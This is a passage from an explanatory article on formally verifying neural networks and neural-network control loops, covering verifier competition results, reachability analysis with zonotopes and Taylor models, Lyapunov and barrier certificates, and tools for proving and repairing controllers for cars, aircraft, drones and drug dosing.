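Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. It finished ahead of programs that university teams had developed over several years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Bak is also one of the organisers and designed some of the questions, although every verifier went through the same automated evaluation. Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it works, but doesn't prove its code is free of errors.

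One set of 100 questions uses networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, like those in the NP-completeness argument. Four verifiers answered all 100. An NP-complete problem can still have many large cases that a good program solves quickly.

Another set concerns a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. To avoid writing specifications for pixels, researchers added a second network that feeds the controller camera images generated from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine verifiers answered all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, which may differ from real camera images.

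The leading verifier's success rate of 94% applies only to the competition's questions, and engineers may not be able to prove the same share of what they want to know. Competing teams proposed many of the questions. For some sets, they removed the questions that a basic method could answer, which made those sets harder. Other sets are now easy for most of the programs.

### Where verifiers still run out of time

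One of the competition's sets comes from six image classifiers trained with the aim of being provably resistant to small changes in an image. Before the contest, the set's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or about 5%.

The rate varied widely between networks. On the worst one, which classified 85.37% of the unaltered pictures correctly, α,β-CROWN proved for 60.28% of the pictures that the answer was correct and would stay the same under brightness changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. It timed out on 14.33%. For the contest, the designer selected 60 of the checks, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck answered 33.

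Results on road signs were worse. The set has three sign-recognition networks, each tested on three pictures at five perturbation bounds, for a total of 45 questions. No verifier proved a network robust on any of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, which shows that these networks are fragile, and the other nine are unresolved.

The competition also includes a much larger network, the image classifier VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. Each specification covers only small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to every pixel, so the result does not show that verifiers can prove arbitrary properties of a network that size.

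The difficulty of verifying a network depends much more on how many neurons can switch on or off within the allowed range of inputs, and on how tightly the verifier can bound their combined effect, than on how many weights the network has. A small change to one picture leaves most neurons unswitched, so the verifier can treat most of even a large image network as a fixed linear formula. An ACAS Xu network is tiny by comparison, but Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers nearly every distance, angle and speed.

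Even for changes to a single picture, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Another set has two small image classifiers called vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters each. Its 200 specifications covered brightness changes of no more than 1/255, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of them within 100 seconds each. A lower-ranked program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The contest could not test those answers well, because the designers had removed the pictures for which they had found a counterexample.

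No specification in the VGGNet16 set covers a general requirement, such as recognising every picture of a dog. The equivalent for a car would be never missing a pedestrian, which nobody can state as a condition on pixels. A separate proof for each camera image would not solve this. A camera taking 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, and engineers can't check them in advance because they don't exist until the car is on the road.

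## Can the whole control loop be proved safe over a period of time?

A vehicle can still become unsafe even if the network steering it is proved never to give a forbidden output. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 ACAS Xu networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, connected the same networks to a simple model of two aircraft and found encounters in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation left.

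Their assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, in one encounter, a tail chase, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

The proof can hold even though the collisions occur, because it covers only a single output, given less than a second before the aircraft would meet. A collision results from a series of outputs and from how the aircraft moves after each one. To rule out a collision, a verifier needs the aircraft's equations of motion as well as the network.

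### Following every possible state

The usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states through the loop instead of simulating one run at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most programs use:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a set.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give for states in that set, for example by bound propagation.
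3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state the system can pass through until the next command, and every state it can be in at the end of that period.
4. Go back to step 2 with the end-of-period set, and repeat until the time limit.

If none of the enclosed states is unsafe, the loop is safe up to the time limit. For the cruise-control car, which gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and has to stay safe for five seconds, the check takes 50 rounds. Step 3 includes the moments between commands because the car could be too close halfway between two commands even if it is far enough away at both.

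The sets in this procedure are over-approximations, but the conclusion is still sound. Let Rₖ be the true set of states after k periods, Sₖ the computed set, and F(S) the set of states that the loop can reach from S in one more period. If Sₖ contains Rₖ, then

Sₖ₊₁ ⊇ F(Sₖ) ⊇ F(Rₖ) = Rₖ₊₁.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) justifies its program by induction. The first computed set contains every starting state, and each new set contains every state that can follow from the set before it, so each set contains every state the system can be in at that time.

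The time limit matters because no program can decide, for every neural network controller, whether the loop will ever reach an unsafe state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant that only stores the network's output as the next state. Their networks imitate a simple computer with a program and two counters. The state holds three numbers, which are the current line of the program and the values of the two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches the "stop" line only if the program halts, and no general method can decide whether a program halts. The networks need only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

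A time limit removes that obstacle, but programs still can't compute the exact reachable set for most nonlinear plants. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe an exact method for ReLU networks that control linear plants in discrete time steps. Bak and Tran note that this method takes a lot of computation when the set of starting states is large. Most programs therefore over-approximate the reachable set, using methods meant to keep the excess small.

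### How the error grows

A small error can grow quickly because each round starts from the set that the last one produced. Take a plant with one state x, whose next value is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ,

and a controller that gives the command uₖ = −0.5xₖ. Together they halve x at every step. If x starts between 1 and 2, it is between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two.

Suppose a program bounds the command u and the plant separately. For x between 1 and 2, u is between −1 and −0.5. The program then adds the two ranges as if any x could occur with any u, which gives a sum between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. But u is −1 only when x is 2, so it can never occur with x = 1.

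| Step | True range | True width | Computed range | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 2.25 |

The true width halves at each step, while the computed width grows by 50%. After ten steps, the true width is about 0.001 and the computed width is about 58.

If the specification forbids x from falling below −0.5, the system is safe, since x never becomes negative. But the program can't prove this, because the range it computes includes −0.75 after two steps. It also can't report a failure, because it has no actual run that reaches −0.75, so it returns "unknown".

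Xie and Alanwar stress that this answer doesn't indicate whether the system is safe. A program may return it for an unsafe system, or for a safe one whose computed sets are too large. An engineer who gets it can only try a more precise method, use a smaller set of starting states, or search for a failing run.

### Keeping each command with its state

The error in the example disappears if the program records which command goes with which state. It can write x as

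x = 1.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1,

which covers the range from 1 to 2. The command is then u = −0.75 − 0.25a, with the same a. Adding the two gives 0.75 + 0.25a, which runs from 0.5 to 1, the exact answer.

A real network isn't exactly linear, so the program needs another term for the error in its description of the network. Suppose it can establish only that the command is within 0.01 of −0.5x. It adds 0.01b, where b is a new number between −1 and 1, and the next state becomes 0.75 + 0.25a + 0.01b. The width is now 0.52 instead of 0.5. At the following step, the controller halves the whole range, including the old error, and the program adds a new error term, so the width is 0.28. Over any number of steps, the errors never add more than 0.04 to the width.

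A set written in this way is called a zonotope. For a system with several states, it is a centre plus a list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Several states can share the same number, so the set can represent that they rise and fall together. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses shared numbers to link the network and the plant, and extends the method from linear relationships to polynomial ones. A polynomial zonotope similarly allows terms such as a² or ab, so it can describe curved sets.

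A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example,

sin x = x − x³/6 + e, with e between −0.0003 and 0.0003.

In a reachability program, the polynomial's variables can be the starting state and the time, so the program can still track many steps later which starting states lead to which later ones. Wang and colleagues' POLAR-Express passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer. They contrast this with programs that compute a range of commands and pass it to a separate program for the plant. Such combinations are easier to build, usually take less computation than Taylor models, and often work well on simple problems. But their errors can accumulate badly when the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large.

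The choice of polynomial can also decide whether the loop can be proved safe. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point and can be very inaccurate further away. Some networks replace ReLU with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. Xie and Alanwar found that over the range from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 differs from the sigmoid by up to 3.46, and a higher degree increases the error. A Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole range differs by at most 0.00044.

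They then ran two versions of a reachability program that differed only in this choice. The test system was an oscillator whose damping changes with its position, and it had no neural network. For a large starting set, the sets computed by the Taylor version grew out of control at step 17 of 100, and the program returned "unknown". The Chebyshev version proved the same specification, so the system was safe and the "unknown" result came from a weakness in the Taylor version.

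The benefit was smaller in most of the other tests. With degree-4 polynomials, the Chebyshev version could handle starting ranges 7–22% wider on three families of systems without neural networks, and up to 67% wider on a cart controlled by a neural network.

### Splitting the starting set

A program can also reduce the error by dividing the starting set into pieces and analysing each one separately. In the example, suppose the program ignores the link between x and u but splits the range from 1 to 2 in half. The lower half leads to values from 0.25 to 1 and the upper half to values from 0.5 to 1.25. Together they have a width of 1, compared with 1.5 without splitting. With n equal pieces, the width after one step is

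0.5 + 1/n,

so ten pieces give 0.6, close to the true width of 0.5.

Splitting works with any kind of set, and different processors can analyse the pieces at the same time. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of states, as it does when a verifier splits a network's inputs. Splitting each of a small drone's 12 states into ten produces a trillion pieces, so programs usually split only some of the states or split them into fewer pieces.

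### What current programs can prove

In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, four programs attempted 12 control tasks on the same hardware. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax models the network as updating its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which changes the verdict on one pendulum task.

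The table gives the verdicts of the other three programs on some of the tasks, with times in seconds.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 |
| Simple car model reaches a target | Proved, 8.0 | Proved, 10.5 | Proved, 7.1 |
| Quadrotor reaches a set height | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
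| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | Failed, 5.6 | Failed, 1.2 | Failed, 0.4 |
| Airplane stays within limits | Failed, 6.8 | Failed, 6.1 | Failed, 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

All four programs proved that the cruise-control car keeps its distance, and immrax took only 0.12 seconds. The proofs cover only starting speeds of 32 to 32.2 metres a second for the lead car and 30 to 30.2 for the following car, so the lead car is pulling away when it starts to brake. They don't cover cases where the following car is already closing in at that point.

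The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, modelled with 12 state variables. Its starting position and velocity are uncertain by up to 0.4 in each direction, and it has five seconds to reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres. CROWN-Reach needed nearly an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove that the drone completes the task only after its developers shrank each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original set.

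CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it couldn't settle the first double-pendulum task, which the other two programs proved by splitting. An "unknown" from a single program is weak evidence that current methods can't settle a task. The names of the two pendulum controllers are a poor guide to their safety, because the "more robust" one had to stay within tighter limits.

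In the airplane task, a network with 12 inputs and six outputs must keep a simplified aircraft's sideways position and three angles between −1 and 1 for two seconds. When every starting value is at its highest, the aircraft drifts too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. Because an ordinary simulation has small numerical errors, CORA and JuliaReach also enclosed the failing run in a reachable set to show that the true run fails too.

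The specification gives that controller little margin for error, because all three angles can start at their limit of 1 and the aircraft may already be moving sideways. The failure shows that the network doesn't meet the specification, but not that a better network could.

No program solved the docking task. A spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target in each of two directions, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres a second in each. For 40 seconds it must keep its speed, in metres a second, at or below

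0.2 + 0.002054 × distance to the target in metres.

Simulated runs looked safe, but CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the competition's only nonlinear specification. The small safety margin probably adds to the difficulty. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 metres a second and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, so a computed set that overestimates the speed by 2% would cross the limit.

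### When the verdict depends on the pilot

Another task uses VerticalCAS, a set of nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is already descending, and a second aircraft, the intruder, starts 129 to 133 feet below it. The pilot's aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds. An advisory usually leaves the pilot a choice of three accelerations, so the programs checked two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

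| Starting descent, feet a second | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Failed |
| 25.5 | Failed | Failed |
| 28.5 | Failed | Failed |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave matching results on all eight cases. JuliaReach was run only on the four cases with the middle response, and its results matched theirs.

The middle case at 22.5 feet a second passes by a small margin. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and the advisory is to stop descending from the first second. With the middle response, an upward acceleration of 9.4 feet per second squared, the aircraft is 111.2 feet above the intruder after one second and 102.8 feet after two, and then starts to climb. With the worst response, 8.05 feet per second squared, the heights after one, two and three seconds are 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, so the aircraft breaks the limit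 in the third second.

At 25.5 feet a second, no network could have passed. Even if the pilot pulled up from the start at 10.7 feet per second squared, the strongest response the task allows, the aircraft would be only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. The failures in the last two rows therefore come from the starting conditions and the limits on acceleration, and aren't evidence of a fault in the networks.

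A failure in this test also does not mean a collision, since the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing their horizontal separation and the test ends with 15 seconds left. The proofs don't cover the full specification, which includes every sequence of pilot choices, because the programs checked only two fixed habits. Always taking the closest option may change later advisories, so that habit does not necessarily produce the worst outcome after ten seconds.

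### The size of the systems

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks in these tasks as fairly simple. Each has at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs that feed the plant, and none uses camera images. Verifiers can check the much larger VGGNet16 against small changes to one image, but a proof about a control loop has to cover a range of states over many passes through the network.

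Frequent commands make the problem harder. In one task, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and gives a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 rounds. CORA proved this task safe only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original set.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's competition, which used the same 12 tasks. The four programs that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts as before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Faster programs can split a starting set into more pieces in the same time, but in 2026 the extra speed did not settle any of the open tasks.

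### Working backwards from a collision

The competition's programs work forwards from small starting sets. Bak and Tran wanted to cover every encounter the ACAS Xu networks were built to handle, so they started from the collisions and worked backwards. Their program divides the collision states into small pieces. For each piece, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, runs the networks on those states, and keeps only the states where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a valid starting state, with the intruder more than 60,760 feet away.

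Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of combinations of input values, so the program can run the networks on each one instead of reasoning about their neurons. The method works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few input variables.

With coarse rounding, the program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one 159-second encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind, where a tiny movement can make its measured direction jump from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

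For an aircraft whose own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, the program proved safety by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and finding no path to a collision. The proof applies to the controller with rounding, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the rounding step too. It also checks for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet a second, just below that speed range, the original networks allowed a collision.

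Random simulation would probably have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each, the number that earlier certification work used. When the aircraft flew at the same height, batches averaged about 17 near-collisions. When they started at different heights and were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. These averages don't estimate the risk in real flight, because the simulations drew every speed and direction with equal probability.

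## Can safety be proved for unlimited time, and can an unsafe controller be repaired?

The competition's cruise-control proofs cover five seconds, but a driver may follow another car for hours. Extending the same analysis often fails because its errors can grow with every step. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem with a certificate, a function of the state that has to meet a condition over a single step. If the condition holds for every state in a region that the system can't leave, it holds at every step, however long the system runs.

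### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that works like energy. It is lowest at the target and falls as the system runs. Suppose the loop takes state x to state x′ in one step, and the target is x*. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives three conditions:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state in the region
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every state in the region, where κ is a fixed number above zero.

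The loop that halves its state at every step has x′ = 0.5x and a target of 0. The function V = x² is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else, and

V(x′) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² = 0.25V(x),

so the third condition holds with κ = 0.75. After k steps, V is 0.25ᵏ times its starting value, so x approaches 0 from any starting point.

A real network would only approximate the command −0.5x. If its error is at most 0.01, then |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.01, which is less than |x| only when |x| is above 0.02. V may rise closer to the target, but a state within 0.02 stays within 0.02, and a state further away at least halves its distance from that zone at every step. Proofs about trained certificates often exclude a small zone like this, partly because a trained V is rarely exactly zero at the target.

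The same approach can cover wind or other disturbances. If a disturbance can raise V by at most v in one step, the third condition becomes V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v. If v ≤ κρ for some level ρ, a system that starts with V at or below ρ stays there forever, because V after each step is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h proves that the system stays safe, but not that it reaches a target. It is zero or above in the safe region and negative outside it. For a loop that moves in steps from state x to state x′, it is enough to prove that h(x′) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0, because a run that starts in the safe region then never leaves it.

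In the halving example, the specification forbids x from falling below −0.5, so let h = x + 0.5. Then

h(x′) = 0.5x + 0.5 = 0.5h(x) + 0.25,

which is positive whenever h(x) is zero or above. One line of algebra proves the system safe forever, whereas the program that bounded the command and the plant separately had to answer "unknown" after two steps.

If the plant moves continuously, the condition requires h's rate of change to be at least −αh for some α above zero. This limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as the state nears the boundary, where h can't fall at all. Engineers also use barrier functions to filter a controller's commands while it runs.

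### Why a certificate may be missing

A certificate often covers only some starting states, because a controller may be unable to recover from the others. Suppose x′ = 2x + u, and the controller's command is −1.5x but the motor limits it to between −1 and 1. From x = 0.9, the state goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and then keeps halving. From x = 1.1, it goes to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 and never returns. V = x² can certify any range of starting states strictly between −1 and 1, but no certificate can cover a start at 1.1. The full set of states from which a system reaches its target is called the region of attraction.

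Engineers can also fail to find a certificate that exists. Take a system with two state variables, where

x′ = 0.5x + 2y and y′ = 0.5y.

The system always settles at zero, but V = x² + y² doesn't prove this, because V rises from 1 to 4.25 in one step from x = 0 and y = 1. The function V = x² + 10y² does prove it, and falls from 10 to 6.5 on the same step. An engineer who tried only the first function might wrongly suspect the controller.

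No program can determine for every system whether it will stay safe for unlimited time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 proof that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Schilling and Zimmermann's result sets a similar limit for neural network controllers. A certificate that passes its check is still a valid proof of safety, but a failed search for one may not show whether the system is safe.

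### Checking a certificate with a network verifier

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can treat the controller, the plant's equations and V as one large function and check the conditions as it would any network specification. It only has to check one step ahead, so errors don't build up over time.

The verifier needs a range for each input, which together form a box B, but the region that the certificate covers usually has a curved edge. Li and colleagues therefore define the region as the part of the box where V is below some level ρ. For every x in B, the verifier must prove that either

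- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region, or
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is also in B.

A run that starts in the region can then never leave it, because V keeps falling and the state stays in the box. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box would be simpler, but that condition would often fail in the corners even when a useful certificate exists.

### Training the certificate and the controller together

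For most nonlinear systems, nobody can guess a suitable V, so researchers often make V a neural network too and train it together with the controller. The usual method, counterexample-guided training, is a cycle:

1. Train the controller and V to meet the conditions on a sample of states.
2. Search for a state that violates the conditions.
3. Add that state to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more violations, run a verifier over the whole box.

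Some programs use the verifier to search for violations, while others use a faster method that follows the gradient towards larger violations. Only the final verification counts as a proof, since a search can miss violations.

This cycle often needs a good starting controller, because otherwise violations can appear faster than training removes them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier training stage to produce one. This stage trains V to approach 1 for states that never reach the target and to stay below 1 for states that do, so V also estimates the region of attraction. Training then draws states from both sides of the region's estimated edge, which matters because the region can be tiny. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, it filled less than 1% of the final training box, so nearly all random samples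 would have fallen outside it.

Their certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. On the systems they could formally verify, their extended version of α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver used in earlier studies.

Counterexample-guided training can also produce a network that satisfies the conditions but is slow to verify, because the training corrects violations at individual states while the verifier has to bound whole regions. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) build the verifier's bounds into the training. Their program divides the box into smaller boxes, computes the worst possible violation in each, and adjusts both networks to reduce it. It then splits the boxes that remain unproved and repeats the process.

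They tested this on a drone that moves in a vertical plane and compared it with the counterexample-guided method of *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024).

| What the controller receives | Verification time, earlier method | Verification time, new method | Increase in certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times |
| Sensor outputs | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

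These increases are in volume, which exaggerates the practical gain. The drone's state has six dimensions (two positions, an angle and their rates of change), so a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The speed advantage also seems to depend on the set-up, since the 2026 tutorial reports that certified training made verification only five times faster for a drone of this kind.

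Even this drone is a small system, and Shi and colleagues note that current work on Lyapunov certificates focuses on systems with few inputs. None of these proofs covers a controller that steers by camera.

### Proving that the network stays within safe limits

For well-studied problems such as car following, engineers may already know which commands are safe in each state. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this knowledge in a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from an envelope, a rule that defines which commands are permitted in each state. The network can choose any permitted command, for example to save energy or make the ride more comfortable.

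Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres a second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and gets a new command every 0.1 seconds. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed. Holding its speed until the next command would use up another metre, so the envelope permits this only if the gap is over 11 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would use up 1.01 metres and raise the braking distance to 10.4, so the gap must be over 11.41 metres.

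The safety proof has two parts:

1. If the car can still avoid a collision by braking, every permitted command keeps it in such a state until the next command.
2. In every such state, the network gives a permitted command.

A two-part proof shows that the car never hits the one ahead, however long the trip. Engineers prove the first part once, in a logic for physical systems that can handle differential equations even when nobody can solve them exactly. A network verifier proves the second part without having to track the car's motion. The proof assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so it doesn't cover sudden braking.

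The second part is still hard, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' program replaces each curve with straight lines that enclose it and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. The approximation can produce false alarms, so the program checks each possible violation against the original curves. For car following, it either proved a network safe or listed all its violations in 47 to 300 seconds.

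They also tested eight of the nine VerticalCAS networks. Each has 270 ReLU neurons and handles one previous advisory. In the tests, the intruder flew level, 6 to 40 seconds from a possible collision and up to 8,000 feet above or below. The program proved the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, each in under half an hour. The other six were unsafe. The program took about four to five and a half hours on each to find every region of violations, and there were 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network.

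In one of these encounters, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. The network switched to an advisory to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. Even the two safe networks failed in some encounters when the intruder was climbing or descending.

Another test used a network that steers an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but the program proved it unsafe in large parts of its input range because it could not handle some unlikely gusts. Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem.

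VerSAILLE works only if somebody has already proved an envelope safe. If the envelope is stricter than necessary, a network may fail the check for giving a harmless command.

### Joining proofs about the network and the plant

VerSAILLE's two parts come from different programs, and its developers combined them by hand. This could introduce a mistake if, for example, one program used feet and the other metres. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents a language called Vehicle that reduces this risk. An engineer writes the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it for both the network verifier and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Vehicle works with the proof assistants Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra.

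Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the latest sensor reading s and the previous one r, and returns a change in sideways velocity, u. The verifier has to prove that

|u + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever s and r are between −3.25 and 3.25.

This one condition keeps the car on the road forever. If the car is at p now and was at q one step earlier, it would move to 2p − q if nothing changed, so its next position is

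2p − q + u + the change in wind.

The network's command u is less than 1.25 from −2s + r. Since s and r equal p and q apart from sensor error, p and q cancel out, leaving less than 1.25 from the network, at most 1 from the wind and at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 from the sensor. The car is therefore less than 3 units from the middle of the road. The next sensor reading is then below 3.25 in size, which is within the range the verifier checked, so the same argument applies at every later step.

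Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply the same approach to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their network receives the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons. If c is the concentration when a dose is due, the network must satisfy

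c + the peak concentration from the new dose alone ≤ the safe limit.

For example, if the limit is 20 and c is 15, the new dose may add at most 5. Doses must be far enough apart that each one peaks before the next is given. The drug already in the blood can then only decline from c, and the new dose can't add more than its peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, and Rocq checked the argument. In the patient model, the peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear and an ordinary network verifier could prove it.

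The published theorem counts only the doses the network gives, not any drug already in the blood. The argument should extend to that drug if its level is already falling. The proof also relies on the network verifier's answer, which Rocq accepts without checking, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the result.

The proof also does not show whether the treatment would work. A network that gave almost no drug would meet the limit too, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate their network's dosing. They trained it on 50 simulated patients, using a simple model in which patients take the drug by mouth, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections.

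### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but this may change its behaviour everywhere and cause new failures. Blocking only the last command before an accident may not prevent it, because a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. Kresse and colleagues' program, ReachECO, uses the failed reachability analysis to find which earlier commands to change.

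ReachECO works only on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of boxes, called policy cells, and give one fixed command in each. The researchers used controllers that they could train like neural networks and then run as digital logic circuits. The repair procedure has four main steps:

1. Follow the reachable states forward until some of them would become unsafe.
2. Search for a different command at that point that avoids the danger.
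3. If none exists, go back one step and search for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repeat if necessary.
4. Choose one command for each cell that meets all the requirements found so far, stay close to the original controller, and resume the analysis from the earliest step affected.

The program stops when it reaches its time limit or when every state reachable at the next step is already in the current set. In the second case no new states can appear, so the repaired controller is safe for unlimited time. If the program can't find a repair, it returns "unknown". Kresse and colleagues proved that the procedure always finishes and that any controller it certifies is safe under the plant's equations.

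| Task | Controllers certified | Time for repair and proof | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 seconds on average | 12.6% on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 seconds | 39 |

In the cruise-control task, the car ahead drives at a constant speed. The starting states included about 96% of the states from which the car behind could still avoid a collision. When the researchers gave ReachECO advance information about which states made a collision unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the cells. Retraining the same controllers with that information also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells. The repairs did not make the controllers worse at the task, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

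No program in the 2025 competition could prove the docking task safe for the full set of starting states. ReachECO handled a larger set and followed it for more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft had docked. Before repair, one of the three controllers had stayed safe in only 75.9% of 1,000 simulated runs. However, the competition's network has still not been proved safe, and it is harder to analyse than these controllers, for which ReachECO never has to bound a network's output over a range of inputs.

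The car that had to avoid two obstacles had passed 1,000 simulated runs before the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The simulated runs almost never entered some of the cells that ReachECO changed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare failures or whether the over-approximation caused a false alarm. In either case, the proof required changing only 39 cells.

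Larger systems will be harder to repair, because the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. One docking controller had only four inputs, two positions and two speeds. Its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, so the controller had more than 330 million cells. Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge is scaling to systems with more state variables.

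## What can a proof of safety leave out?

A proof of safety applies to a model of the system. The proof assumes a certain set of inputs, certain equations of motion, sensor errors within stated limits, exact arithmetic and a verifier without bugs. If any of these assumptions is false, a car that was proved safe can still crash.

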